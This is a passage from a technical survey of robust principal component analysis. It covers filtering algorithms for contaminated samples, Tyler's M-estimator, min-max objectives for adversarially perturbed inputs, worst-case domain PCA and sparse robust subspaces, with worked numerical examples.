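Statisticians had earlier used robust estimates of the covariance matrix, whose top eigenvectors give a subspace. Xu and colleagues note that many such estimators, including the classical M-estimators, have breakdown points that shrink like 1/d. The minimum volume ellipsoid, the smallest ellipsoid that contains a chosen share of the samples, has the highest possible breakdown point, close to 50%, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Projection pursuit looks for one direction at a time that maximises a robust measure of spread. Its breakdown point need not fall with the dimension, but finding the best direction is also intractable in general, and errors can accumulate from one direction to the next. ROBPCA, which Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden published in 2005, combines projection pursuit with robust covariance estimation. It uses projections to find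 the least outlying samples, fits a subspace to them, and computes a robust covariance matrix inside it. With its usual setting it tolerates about 25% outliers, and users can raise this towards 50% if they accept a less precise estimate. These breakdown points apply to covariance matrices, which can grow without limit. Because a subspace can never be more than 90 degrees off, newer work studies when recovery is exact.

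### Outliers that share a subspace

One robust covariance estimate does have a sharp theorem for subspaces. Tyler's M-estimator repeatedly replaces a matrix A with the sum of

xxᵀ/(xᵀA⁻¹x)

over all samples, rescaled to trace 1. The length of a sample cancels out, so distance alone gives an outlier no influence. Lerman and Zhang (2026), in *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery*, proved that A converges to a matrix whose column space is exactly the true subspace under two conditions:

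- The clean samples make up at least a share k/d of the data.
- Every other proper subspace contains fewer samples per dimension than the true one.

For k = 10 and d = 100, this allows 90% outliers. Hardt and Moitra showed in 2013 that, assuming a standard conjecture, the problem is computationally hard in the worst case when the clean share is below k/d. But Lerman and Maunu describe methods that tolerate any fixed share of Gaussian outliers if there are enough samples.

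The second condition is easy to violate. For example, a dataset of 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions might have 100 clean samples spread evenly over a ten-dimensional subspace, which is 10 samples per dimension. If 11 of the 900 outliers lie on a common line and the rest are in general position, the line has 11 samples per dimension. The theorem then applies to the line, and Tyler's estimator converges to it instead of the clean subspace.

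Lerman and Zhang argue that their two conditions can be viewed as the weakest possible, since two subspaces with equally many samples per dimension cannot be told apart. This is true if the subspaces have the same dimension. But a user who knows that k is 10 could still prefer the subspace with 100 samples to any ten-dimensional subspace containing the line, which would have only about 20. If more than 100 outliers lie in another ten-dimensional subspace, however, even an exhaustive search for the ten-dimensional subspace with the most samples returns the wrong one.

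Noise makes the problem worse, because a method must then count samples near a subspace as well as those exactly on it. Lerman and Maunu give an example with 10 clean points around one line and 6 outliers around each of two others. The two outlier lines are close together, so a line between them has 12 points nearby, more than the 10 around the clean line. They warn that such structure occurs in practice, since subgroups of outliers in collections of faces or handwritten digits can lie in low-dimensional subspaces of their own.

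Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, gave what they believe is the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee that makes no assumptions about how the clean samples spread or the outliers align. Their algorithm looks for a small ellipsoid that contains most of the samples, then returns the subspace spanned by the ellipsoid's long directions.

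The algorithm may return a subspace much larger than one that already fits most of the samples. For any g below 1/8, if a subspace of dimension (1 − 8g)d lies very close to all but a share α of the samples, the algorithm finds a subspace of dimension at most (1 − g)d that is close to all but a share of order α/g. With g = 0.1, the original subspace fills 20% of the dimensions, while the returned one may fill up to 90%. Unit-length samples are also guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the returned subspace only if they lie within 10⁻⁴⁰ of the original one, which in practice means exactly on it.

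## Contaminated samples in high dimension: filtering before PCA

The guarantees for outlier pursuit, and most of those for least-distance methods, require the clean samples to lie in or near a low-dimensional subspace. Real data often vary in every direction, so such a subspace may not exist. Researchers in theoretical computer science instead assume that the clean samples are independent draws from a distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Under strong contamination, an adversary inspects the samples and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points. The aim is to find a unit vector u along which the true variance, uᵀΣu, is close to its maximum, the operator norm ‖Σ‖.

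The theorems assume that the clean distribution has mean zero. If it does not, users can pair up the samples and subtract one from the other within each pair. This removes the mean, keeps the principal directions and at most doubles the fraction of corrupted samples.

### Why the error need not grow with the dimension

Discarding unusually long samples does not remove every harmful outlier. In 10,000 dimensions, a sample from a standard Gaussian distribution has length about 100. If 1% of the samples are outliers of length 100 that all point the same way, their lengths look normal, but they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. For a fixed fraction of such outliers, the added variance grows in proportion to the dimension. The outliers are easy to identify once the data is projected onto that direction, because they lie at 100 and clean samples rarely go beyond 4. PCA can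 find the direction because harmful outliers increase the variance along it.

The guarantees rely on the clean data being subgaussian, meaning that its tails in every direction fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with comparable variance. With enough samples, deleting any share ε of the clean ones multiplies the variance in every direction by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, where γ is of order ε log(1/ε) and this order does not depend on the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues call this property stability. For a Gaussian, deleting the most extreme 1% of values along one direction removes about 8% of the variance in that direction.

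Stability also makes it easy to estimate the true variance along a given direction by squaring the projections, dropping the largest 2ε share and averaging the rest. In *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020) prove that this trimmed variance has relative error of order ε log(1/ε) in all directions at once. They advise against estimating the whole covariance matrix first, because known efficient methods need on the order of d² samples for that, whereas PCA on clean data needs only on the order of d.

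### The basic filter

The algorithm of Jambulapati and colleagues alternates between PCA and a check on its result.

1. Give each of the n samples the weight 1/n.
2. Add up the matrices xxᵀ, each multiplied by its sample's weight, and compute the top eigenvector u of the sum M.
3. Compute the trimmed variance along u.
4. If uᵀMu exceeds the trimmed variance by at most a relative tolerance of order ε log(1/ε), return u.
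5. Otherwise, take the samples with the largest squared projections a = (uᵀx)² until their weights add up to 2ε. Multiply each of these weights by 1 − a/a_max, where a_max is the largest squared projection, and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the true variance along u is close to the largest true variance in any direction. The adversary's deletions can lower the variance in any direction only slightly, and the inserted points can only raise it, so the largest eigenvalue of M is at least roughly the largest true variance. Step 4 confirms that nearly all the variance along u is genuine.

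If the algorithm does not stop, outliers must be causing the excess variance. By stability, the clean samples in the extreme group contribute little variance, so the outliers contribute more than half of the group's variance. Each sample loses weight in proportion to its contribution, so the outliers lose more weight in total than the clean samples. Since the outliers start with a total weight of at most ε, the clean samples lose at most ε in total.

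In this example, 96 clean samples are split equally among the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. There are also four outliers, at (0, 20), (0, −20), (0, 10) and (0, −10). We set ε to 4% and the tolerance to 10%.

In the first round, M has a variance of 3.84 horizontally and 10.96 vertically, so u is vertical. Dropping the eight largest squared projections leaves only clean samples, with a trimmed variance of 1. This is well below 10.96, so the filter reduces the weights of the four outliers and of four clean samples. The outliers at height ±20 lose all their weight, those at ±10 lose a quarter, and those four clean samples lose 0.25% each.

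In the second round, the vertical variance is 2.46 and the horizontal variance is still 3.84, so u is horizontal. The trimmed variance is 3.83, which is within the tolerance, and the filter returns the correct direction. Two outliers still have three quarters of their weight, but they no longer affect the answer.

Alternating PCA with sample removal is an older idea. In *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010) proposed HR-PCA, which removes one random sample per round, with probability proportional to its squared projection onto the current subspace. Its breakdown point is 50%, but according to the survey *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), the guarantee for outlier shares up to 50% is only that the captured variance is greater than zero. *Robust PCA in High-dimension* (2012) replaced random removal with gradually reducing the weights of all samples.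 In its simulations, the number of rounds stayed roughly constant, while HR-PCA needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of outliers.

Polynomial-time algorithms with nearly optimal error appeared only in 2020, in work by Jambulapati and colleagues and in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*. The latter paper used robust PCA to find the subspace shared by many small regression problems.

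### Nearly linear running time

The basic filter can be slow because each round filters along only one direction. An adversary can force up to about d rounds by spreading the outliers over many orthogonal directions. Jambulapati and colleagues also gave a faster algorithm, but it has a larger error and requires a condition on the eigenvalues. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed both drawbacks. The table omits constants and, in the running times, logarithmic factors.

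| Algorithm | Share of the largest variance lost | Running time | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | ε log(1/ε) | nd²/ε | None |
| Faster algorithm of Jambulapati and colleagues | √(ε log(1/ε) log d) | nd/ε^4.5 + ndm/ε^1.5 | At most m eigenvalues of Σ close to the largest |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | ε log(1/ε) | nd/ε² | None |
| Lanczos algorithm, clean data only | ε log(1/ε) | nd/√ε | No outliers |

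For ε = 0.1% and d = 10,000, the loss in the second row is about 25%, compared with 0.7% in the others.

The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires ε to be below a small constant and n to be at least a constant times d/ε². With probability at least 0.99, the output u then satisfies

uᵀΣu ≥ (1 − O(ε log(1/ε)))·‖Σ‖.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, d/ε² is ten million samples. Even clean data require this many for the same accuracy, up to logarithmic factors.

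The main new idea is to filter along a random combination of the leading eigenvectors instead of the top one alone. The algorithm draws a Gaussian vector g and multiplies it p times by the current matrix M to get v = Mᵖg, which scales the component of g along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue to the power p. With d = 10,000 and p = 921, an eigenvector with 1% less variance than the top one is given about 10,000 times less weight. An adversary can hide outliers from a filter along a fixed eigenvector by making them orthogonal to it, but cannot reliably make them orthogonal to v, because the outliers are placed before the algorithm draws g.

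Diakonikolas and colleagues measure progress by the sum of the eigenvalues of M, each raised to the power 2p + 1. This sum reflects all the large eigenvalues, and each round multiplies it by at most 1 − γ on average until the variance along the leading directions comes from the clean samples. Only the final stage needs p as large as order log(d)/ε, so the algorithm starts with p of order log d and doubles it at each stage. This reduces the running time from nd/ε³ to nd/ε².

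The output is also random. Suppose the true variance is 1 in d/(1 + γ) directions and zero in the others, and the outliers add variance in those other directions so that M is the identity matrix. All directions then look equally good, and a deterministic rule might try every direction with zero true variance before it reached one with true variance 1. On average, a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of a random direction's squared length lies in the directions with true variance 1, so a random direction is usually good enough.

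No algorithm can improve on the theorem's accuracy by more than the logarithmic factor. A Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction is very similar to one with variance 1 + ε in a single hidden direction. An adversary who controls a share ε of the samples can therefore make the second look exactly like the first. The data then contain no information about the hidden direction, so any algorithm loses a share of the variance of order ε.

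The proof uses a tolerance of 250γ and takes γ to be at least 20ε, so as written it covers only ε below 1/5,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants.

The guarantee also covers only the learned direction, not perturbed test inputs. It assumes that all but a fraction ε of the training samples are untouched, so it does not apply when every sample is slightly perturbed.

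A linear autoencoder with k > 1 needs more than one direction. The natural approach is deflation, which finds one direction, projects it out of the data and repeats. As in projection pursuit, errors from each step carry over to the next. *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* (2024) analyses when deflation keeps all or nearly all of the accuracy, a question that had received little rigorous study despite the method's popularity.

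### A single pass over the data

The same approach works when the data are too large to store. Each filter removes the samples whose squared projection onto some vector v exceeds a random threshold, so the algorithm only has to store v and the threshold. It can then check each new sample against the stored filters. This takes about d/ε numbers, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms had to store the whole data set, which takes at least about d²/ε² numbers. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this reduces storage from about ten billion numbers to about 100,000.

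The streaming algorithm's guarantee requires many more samples, about d²/ε⁵. In the same example that is 10¹⁶, far more than any practical data set contains, although this is an upper bound and the algorithm may need fewer. The guarantee also assumes a weaker adversary, which must choose a corrupted distribution in advance, within total variation distance ε of the clean one, and cannot inspect the samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether a streaming algorithm can achieve the optimal number of samples or withstand strong contamination.

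### Corrupted blocks of a symmetric matrix

Sometimes the data are a symmetric n × n matrix of pairwise measurements, and a corrupted item spoils its measurements with other corrupted items. In *Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models*, Ivkov and Schramm (2026) let an adversary rewrite a block formed by εn rows and the same εn columns. The clean matrix is

X = (λ/n)·vvᵀ + G,

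where v is the signal, λ its strength and G a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with variance 1/n in each off-diagonal entry. The goal is to recover the top eigenvector of X. A single huge number on the diagonal is again enough to ruin ordinary PCA.

The remedy is again a filter, but it removes coordinates instead of samples. The top eigenvector of X is spread out, so no εn coordinates hold much of its squared length. While the top eigenvector of the corrupted matrix is too concentrated, the algorithm picks one of its εn largest coordinates, with probability proportional to the squared entry, and deletes that row and column. Each deletion hits a corrupted coordinate with probability at least ½, so with high probability the process ends after at most 4εn deletions. If the entries of v are random signs, the squared inner product of the result with the true top eigenvector is at least

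1 − C·ε log(1/ε)·(t/(t − 2))³, where t = λ + 1/λ

and C is a constant. The last factor is about 7 for λ = 4 and 125 for λ = 2, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1, where the signal disappears into the noise. The running time is of order εn⁴, although every step is a standard eigenvector computation, a sort or a deletion.

Ivkov and Schramm use the result as a starting point for approximate message passing, a family of iterative methods that can exploit further knowledge of v, such as that its entries are non-negative. Their guarantee holds only if the corruption stays inside one block. It remains open whether these methods can be made robust to a constant fraction of corrupted entries scattered over the whole matrix.

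### PCA as a step inside other robust methods

Filters for estimating a mean also rely on PCA, because outliers that shift the mean of the data create extra variance in the direction of the shift. If the true mean has at most k nonzero coordinates, the filter only needs to check directions with at most k nonzero coordinates, which greatly reduces the number of samples needed. But this check is a sparse PCA problem, which is NP-hard in general. The standard convex relaxation takes at least on the order of d⁴ time with existing solvers, and a filter has to solve it repeatedly.

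Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduced this running time to order d² + d·k^(O(log k)). Their algorithm either certifies that no k-sparse direction has variance above 2 or returns evidence of a variance of at least 1. This evidence can be a direction with up to order k² nonzero coordinates or a feasible solution of the convex relaxation. To find it, the algorithm links strongly correlated coordinates in a graph and searches small neighbourhoods. When k is at most a power of log d, the running time is of order d², which for d = 100,000 is 10¹⁰ instead of 10²⁰, ignoring constants. For such k, a variant that works directly on a small number of samples takes time of order d^1.72.

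The resulting filters estimate the mean with an error that does not grow with d or k:

- For distributions with bounded covariance and bounded fourth moments in each coordinate, the error is of order √ε, from about k⁴ log(d)/ε samples.
- For subgaussian distributions with identity covariance, it is of order ε up to logarithmic factors, from about k² log(d)/ε² samples.

Estimating each coordinate separately would increase the error by a factor of √k. Iakovidis and Pensia also found that earlier proofs for subgaussian data had applied a concentration inequality where it does not hold. Their proof gives the first valid polynomial-time guarantee of this kind for general subgaussian data with identity covariance.

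Robust PCA can provide a starting point for phase retrieval, a problem from optics and crystallography. The task is to recover a signal x* from measurements y = (aᵀx*)² + noise, where the vectors a are known. Gradient descent works if it starts close enough to x* or −x*, and the top eigenvector of the covariance of the vectors ya gives a suitable direction. An adversary who replaces a share ε of the pairs (a, y) can ruin this starting point. Buna and Rebeschini (2025) gave a robust version of this initialization step, but it takes exponential time.

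Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, made the running time polynomial by truncating the vectors ya according to their length and applying an existing filter for robust PCA. If the cutoff is too low, it changes the top eigenvector, and if it is too high, the filter's guarantee no longer applies. For noise of standard deviation σ, the error is of order σ√ε/‖x*‖, and the number of measurements grows almost linearly with the signal's dimension. The nearly linear-time algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues could replace the slower filter, but so far this requires more measurements. Das and Batra leave open whether the truncated vectors are stable, in the sense defined above, with the smaller number of measurements.

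## Worst-case reconstruction error and what it reduces to

Filters and outlier methods repair training data that contain gross errors. The min-max approach starts from clean training data and is designed for new inputs that an adversary has shifted slightly. "Adversarial PCA" can refer to at least three objectives of this kind. They all reduce to ordinary PCA when there is no adversary, but can otherwise give different subspaces.

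Here P is an orthogonal projector of rank k < d, and r = x − Px is the residual of a clean point x. The adversary knows P and x and adds to x a perturbation e, chosen separately for each sample. The size of e is at most δ, measured in the ℓ2 norm unless another norm is named.

### Comparing the output with the clean point

A denoiser receives x + e and should return x. Its squared error is

‖x − P(x + e)‖² = ‖r − Pe‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖Pe‖².

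The last step is Pythagoras, since r is perpendicular to the subspace and Pe lies in it. The adversary can only influence ‖Pe‖, which is at most κδ, where κ is the robustness parameter of P. The worst-case error is therefore ‖r‖² + κ²δ², and over n samples it adds up to

PCA error + nκ²δ².

For an ℓ2 budget, κ is always 1. The adversary then adds nδ² to the error whatever the subspace, so the principal subspace remains the best choice among projectors of rank k. Maps that also shrink their output can do better, for example when the inputs are noisy as well.

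For other norms, κ depends on the subspace, and accuracy and robustness can conflict. In the four-point example from the first section, with an ℓ∞ budget, the diagonal line has a total worst-case error of 2 + 8δ² and the horizontal axis has 10 + 4δ². Once δ exceeds √2, the best line is one of the coordinate axes, although the diagonal captures far more variance. The next section discusses how to find subspaces with both a small PCA error and a small κ.

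### Comparing the output with the perturbed point

Some applications never see the clean point. An anomaly detector, for instance, computes the residual of whatever input arrives. The squared error is then

‖(x + e) − P(x + e)‖² = ‖r + (I − P)e‖².

Now only the part of e perpendicular to the subspace matters. The adversary does best by pointing e in the direction of r, which lengthens the residual by δ. (If r is zero, any direction perpendicular to the subspace will do.) The maximum is (‖r‖ + δ)², and the total is

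Σ‖rᵢ‖² + 2δ·Σ‖rᵢ‖ + nδ².

The worst-case reconstruction error is the PCA error plus 2δ times the sum of distances from the points to the subspace, plus a constant. Statisticians chose this sum as the objective of least-distance methods to limit the influence of a few distant points, but here it arises from an adversary who makes small changes to every sample. For small δ the problem is close to PCA, and as δ grows it approaches the least-distance problem.

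Iteratively reweighted least squares also applies, with weights of 1 + δ/‖r‖ instead of 1/‖r‖. Because √s is concave in the squared distance s, no round can increase the objective, apart from the effect of the lower limit on the distances. However, the method may not reach the global minimum.

### Protecting the captured variance

The adversary can also try to make the data look as if they had little variance along the chosen subspace. For a single unit vector p, the smallest value of (pᵀ(x + e))² is

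max(0, |pᵀx| − δ‖p‖*)².

Here ‖p‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of pᵀe over perturbations e of size 1. It equals 1 for an ℓ2 budget and the ℓ1 norm of p for an ℓ∞ budget. For a subspace of any dimension and an ℓ2 budget, ‖Px‖ replaces |pᵀx|. He et al. use this objective for sparse PCA when the adversary has a separate budget for each sample.

If every projection is longer than δ, the variance that remains is

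Σ‖Pxᵢ‖² − 2δ·Σ‖Pxᵢ‖ + nδ².

The middle term now penalizes the sum of projection lengths. Between two directions with equal variance, this objective favors the one where a few samples have large projections, since the adversary can take only δ from each of them. It is therefore more sensitive to outliers than PCA.

### The three objectives on the same points

The table applies the formulas to the four-point example and to the 100 horizontal points with one outlier on the vertical axis, using an ℓ2 budget of δ = 0.5. The last column gives the outlier height at which the best line changes from horizontal to vertical.

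| Objective | Four points, diagonal line | Four points, horizontal line | Outlier height that turns the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA error, to minimise | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-case error against the clean point, to minimise | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Worst-case error against the perturbed point, to minimise | 5.83 | 17 | 13.7 |
| Worst-case captured variance, to maximise | 10.51 | 5 | 5.5 |

For the four points, the diagonal is the best direction under every objective, but the outlier threshold differs. Comparing the reconstruction with the clean point leaves PCA's threshold of 10 unchanged, comparing it with the perturbed point raises that threshold, and protecting the captured variance nearly halves it.

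The higher threshold gives modest protection. Raising it to 28.5 takes δ = 5, five times the length of a clean point, and even an unlimited budget cannot raise it above 100, the threshold for the pure sum of distances. Users who expect gross outliers are better off handling them directly than relying on an objective designed for small perturbations.

### A formula that mixes up two of them

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, include an appendix that extends their results to PCA. They treat one direction p at a time and, as ordinary PCA allows, drop ‖x‖² from the squared error, which leaves −(pᵀx)². The appendix then applies the adversary to this shortened loss and prints the result as the worst-case reconstruction error:

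−(|pᵀx| − δ‖p‖*)².

This cannot be right, because a squared length is never negative. When the adversary perturbs the input, the term missing from the shortened loss is ‖x + e‖², which depends on e, so the perturbation that maximizes the shortened loss does not maximize the reconstruction error.

An example with the point (2, 1) and the diagonal line shows how much the two differ. To reduce the captured variance, the adversary moves the point 0.5 towards the origin, parallel to the line. The captured variance falls from 4.5 to 2.63, but the squared residual stays at 0.5. To increase the residual, the adversary has to move the point 0.5 directly away from the line, which raises the squared residual to 1.46 and leaves the captured variance at 4.5. The printed formula gives −2.63 instead of 1.46. Adding back the clean ‖x‖² = 5 gives 2.37, which is also wrong.

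Even for captured variance, the formula holds only when |pᵀx| is at least δ‖p‖*. It comes from a theorem for convex losses, but −(pᵀx)² is concave. If |pᵀx| = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, an ℓ2 adversary can reduce the projection to zero, but the formula gives a variance of 0.09. The appendix also has a plus sign where the reconstruction error needs a minus. None of this affects the main results of Ribeiro and colleagues, which concern regression.

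### Why regression is easier

For linear regression with weights β and a target y, the inner maximum does have a simple form for any norm:

max over ‖e‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + e)ᵀβ)² = (|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖*)².

The prediction is a single number, so the adversary only has to push it as far from y as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues use the formula to relate adversarial training to ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods that penalise large weights.

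*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) gives exact solutions of this kind for many problems, including regression, logistic and hinge losses, and matrix completion with squared error. Its training algorithm computes the worst perturbation of each sample for the current parameters, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed samples. The exact solutions reduce computation because they remove the need for a separate search for perturbations. The paper does not cover PCA reconstruction, and its result for two-layer networks applies to a single classification score, not a reconstructed vector.

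Maurya and colleagues' solution for graphical models is the most relevant one here. The log-likelihood of a Gaussian graphical model depends on a sample x through the quadratic form xᵀΩx. With Ω = (I − W)ᵀ(I − W), this is the squared reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder W on its own input. For an ℓ2 budget, they reduce the inner maximum to a convex problem in one variable, and for an ℓ∞ budget they list a semidefinite programme, a convex problem over matrices. Maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube is NP-hard in general, so the value of such a programme should normally be read as an upper bound on the worst-case reconstruction error. *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers the same classes of problems and adds new generalisation bounds.

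### General linear autoencoders

For a general linear autoencoder W, let v = Wx − x be the error on the clean input. When the target is the clean point, the adversary maximises

‖v + We‖².

For a projector P, v is perpendicular to every output of P, so the cross term between v and Pe is zero. For a general W the cross term remains, and the adversary has to balance pushing in the direction that W stretches most against pushing in the direction of the existing error.

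Let s₁ ≥ … ≥ sₖ be the singular values of W, and let vᵢ be the component of v along the i-th output direction. The best perturbation normally has the component sᵢvᵢ/(λ − sᵢ²) along the i-th input direction, where λ is a multiplier larger than s₁² that makes the length of e equal to δ:

Σ sᵢ²vᵢ²/(λ − sᵢ²)² = δ².

If all the nonzero singular values are equal, as they are for a scaled projector, taking a square root solves this equation. If they are all different, the equation becomes a polynomial equation of degree 2k in λ, and polynomials of degree five or more have no general solution formula.

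A computer can still find the maximum easily. Krainovic and colleagues proved that

max over ‖e‖ ≤ δ of ‖v + We‖² = min over λ ≥ s₁² of λδ² + vᵀ(I − WWᵀ/λ)⁻¹v.

The right-hand side is a convex problem in one variable, however many coordinates the data have. (At λ = s₁² the inverse has to be read as a limit.) One direction of the proof is short. For any perturbation within the budget, adding λ(δ² − ‖e‖²) to the error cannot lower it. Maximising this larger quantity over all e, without any budget, gives the expression on the right. Every λ above s₁² therefore gives an upper bound on the damage. The harder part is that the best of these bounds is exact. The maximisation problem is not convex, but a quadratic problem with a single quadratic constraint still has no gap between the two sides. (The last lines of the printed proof have WᵀW in place of WWᵀ, which makes a difference only if W is not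 symmetric.)

The copying map from the first section, which writes the first coordinate into both outputs, serves as a test. It sends (2, 1) to (2, 2), so v = (0, 1), and s₁² = 2. With δ = 0.5, the expression to minimise is

λ/4 + ½ + λ/(2(λ − 2)).

The dual bound equals 2.75 at λ = 3 and λ = 6, and reaches its minimum of 2.5 at λ = 4. Direct calculation gives the same worst-case error. The adversary changes the first coordinate to 2.5, and the output becomes (2.5, 2.5), whose squared distance from (2, 1) is 2.5. The orthogonal projector onto the diagonal has a worst-case error of only 0.75 on the same point.

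The formula also reproduces both results for projectors. With W = P and v = −r, the matrix inverse leaves v unchanged, so the minimum is ‖r‖² + δ², attained at λ = 1. If the reconstruction is compared with the perturbed point instead, W − I replaces W throughout. For a projector, the minimum is then (‖r‖ + δ)², attained at λ = 1 + ‖r‖/δ.

The exact formula requires an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ budget puts a separate limit on each coordinate, and the maximum then lies at one of the 2ᵈ corners of a cube. For any norm, though, the operator norm of W gives a simple estimate. If K is the largest ratio of ‖We‖ to the size of e, the worst-case error lies between

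‖v‖² + K²δ² and (‖v‖ + Kδ)².

For the lower bound, the adversary picks the perturbation that W stretches most and gives it whichever sign does not reduce the error. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The two bounds differ by at most a factor of two, so the clean error and the operator norm together determine the worst case up to that factor. For the copying map, the bounds are 1.5 and 2.91, and the true value is 2.5.

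Training also requires minimising over W, and each sample has its own best λ. Krainovic and colleagues nevertheless found the best W for data in a subspace with Gaussian noise. This W is a projector followed by shrinkage.

### From the training samples to new data

The objectives so far are sums over known samples. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bounded the expected worst-case error on new data. Their loss for PCA compares the output with the perturbed point. If no data point is longer than B, then with high probability every projector of rank k has an expected worst-case error of at most

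(1/n)Σ‖rᵢ‖² + δ·(B + maxᵢ‖rᵢ‖) + 576·B²k√(d/n),

plus smaller terms that also shrink like 1/√n.

The bound on the error comes from treating the attack as a change of distribution. An adversary who moves every point by at most δ produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the original, where Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The bound holds for the worst distribution within that distance, so it covers a stronger adversary than necessary, one who can leave most points alone and move a few much further than δ.

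The result is too loose for practical use. The largest possible clean error is B², and the third term alone exceeds B² unless n is greater than 331,776·k²d. For k = 10 and d = 100, that is about 3.3 billion samples. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and depend on the dimension, and suggest that a different complexity measure might remove this dependence.

The exact formula gives a much better guarantee if some samples are held out from learning P. Once P has been learned, (‖r‖ + δ)² is a fixed function of a clean sample, with values between 0 and (B + δ)². By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the expected worst-case error exceeds the average over 10,000 held-out samples by at most 1.5% of (B + δ)² with probability 99%, regardless of k and d.

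Tu and colleagues also propose training by minimising the first two terms of their bound. For PCA this would penalise the largest residual, so a single badly fitted sample could dominate the choice of subspace. The exact objective penalises the sum of distances, which has nearly the opposite effect.

### An adversary who picks a domain

Data may come from several hospitals, regions or periods, with no way to know which one future data will resemble. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary choose among such domains instead of perturbing individual points. Each domain has its own covariance matrix, and the method picks the subspace whose worst performance across the domains is best.

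In their example, two equally common domains have variances of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) along three axes. PCA on the pooled data returns the first axis, which captures 45% of the pooled variance but none of the second domain's variance. The direction (√2, 0, √3)/√5 captures 36% of the variance in each domain.

The reconstruction error in a domain is its total variance minus the captured variance, and the total depends on which domain the adversary picks. For example, if the variances along two axes are (1, 0) in one domain and (4, 9) in the other, the totals are 1 and 13.

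- Maximising the smallest captured variance gives the horizontal axis, because the first domain always has the smaller captured variance.
- Minimising the largest error gives the vertical axis, because the second domain always has the larger error. This axis captures nothing in the first domain.
- Dividing each domain's variances by their total first makes the two objectives equivalent. The solution is then a line at 45 degrees, which captures half of the variance in each domain.

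Fries and colleagues prove that the first two objectives differ in general and that this normalisation always makes them agree. They also study regret, which is a domain's extra error compared with the best subspace for that domain alone. The total variance cancels in this difference, so regret is the same whether it is defined by error or by captured variance. In the example, minimising the largest regret gives a line at 66 degrees. Regret has another advantage when some domains are noisier than others, because adding equal noise in all directions to one domain changes its error and captured variance but not its regret.

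FairPCA (Samadi et al., 2018) already minimised the larger of two groups' regrets, to treat both fairly. The new theorem concerns domains outside the training data. If a new domain's covariance is a weighted average of the training covariances, its error cannot exceed the largest training-domain error, because the error of a fixed subspace is linear in the covariance. The chosen subspace is therefore also optimal against an adversary who can pick any such average. The same holds for captured variance and regret, and for the normalised objectives if the covariances are normalised first. If the true solution is unique, estimates from finite data converge to it as every domain's sample grows.

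The solution is harder to compute than in ordinary PCA. Choosing one direction at a time generally does not give the best subspace. StablePCA, a related method from 2025, uses the same convex relaxation as REAPER.

Fries and colleagues tested their methods on measurements of the exchange of carbon dioxide, water and energy between ecosystems and the atmosphere, treating large climate regions as domains. For each of 20 splits, they learned two components from five regions and evaluated them on the others. Compared with pooled PCA, minimising the normalised regret gave a median relative increase in the share of variance explained of 25.6% in the worst training region and 16.6% in the worst new region. The median loss in average performance on the training regions was 7.5%. The theorem does not guarantee the improvement on new regions, because their covariances need not be mixtures of the training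 covariances.

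## Perturbations of every coordinate: subspaces with a small operator norm

If an adversary can shift every coordinate of an input by up to δ, a projector's worst-case error is its PCA error plus nκ²δ², as the previous section showed. Awasthi and colleagues express this trade-off as PCA with a constraint:

minimise ‖X − PX‖² over orthogonal projectors P of rank at most k whose q→2 operator norm is at most κ.

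The user chooses the limit κ. A projector that minimises the worst-case error for some δ also solves this problem when the limit is set to that projector's κ. When q = 2, κ is always 1 and the solution is ordinary PCA.

### What a small κ means

Suppose k = 1, so that P = vvᵀ for a unit vector v. A perturbation e moves the reconstruction by |vᵀe|. With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary does best by shifting every coordinate by δ, with the same sign as the matching entry of v. The reconstruction then moves by δ‖v‖₁, so κ is the ℓ1 norm of v. (Perturbing the code instead of the input leads to the same ℓ1 norm when k = 1, as Vävinggren and colleagues showed.)

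A unit vector with s nonzero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √s, so sparse directions are robust. The table gives four directions in 100 dimensions, with δ = 0.1.

| Unit vector v | κ | Movement κδ | Added squared error κ²δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 entries equal to 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 entries equal to 0.2, the rest zero | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One entry of 0.995, the other 99 equal to 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
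| A single entry of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

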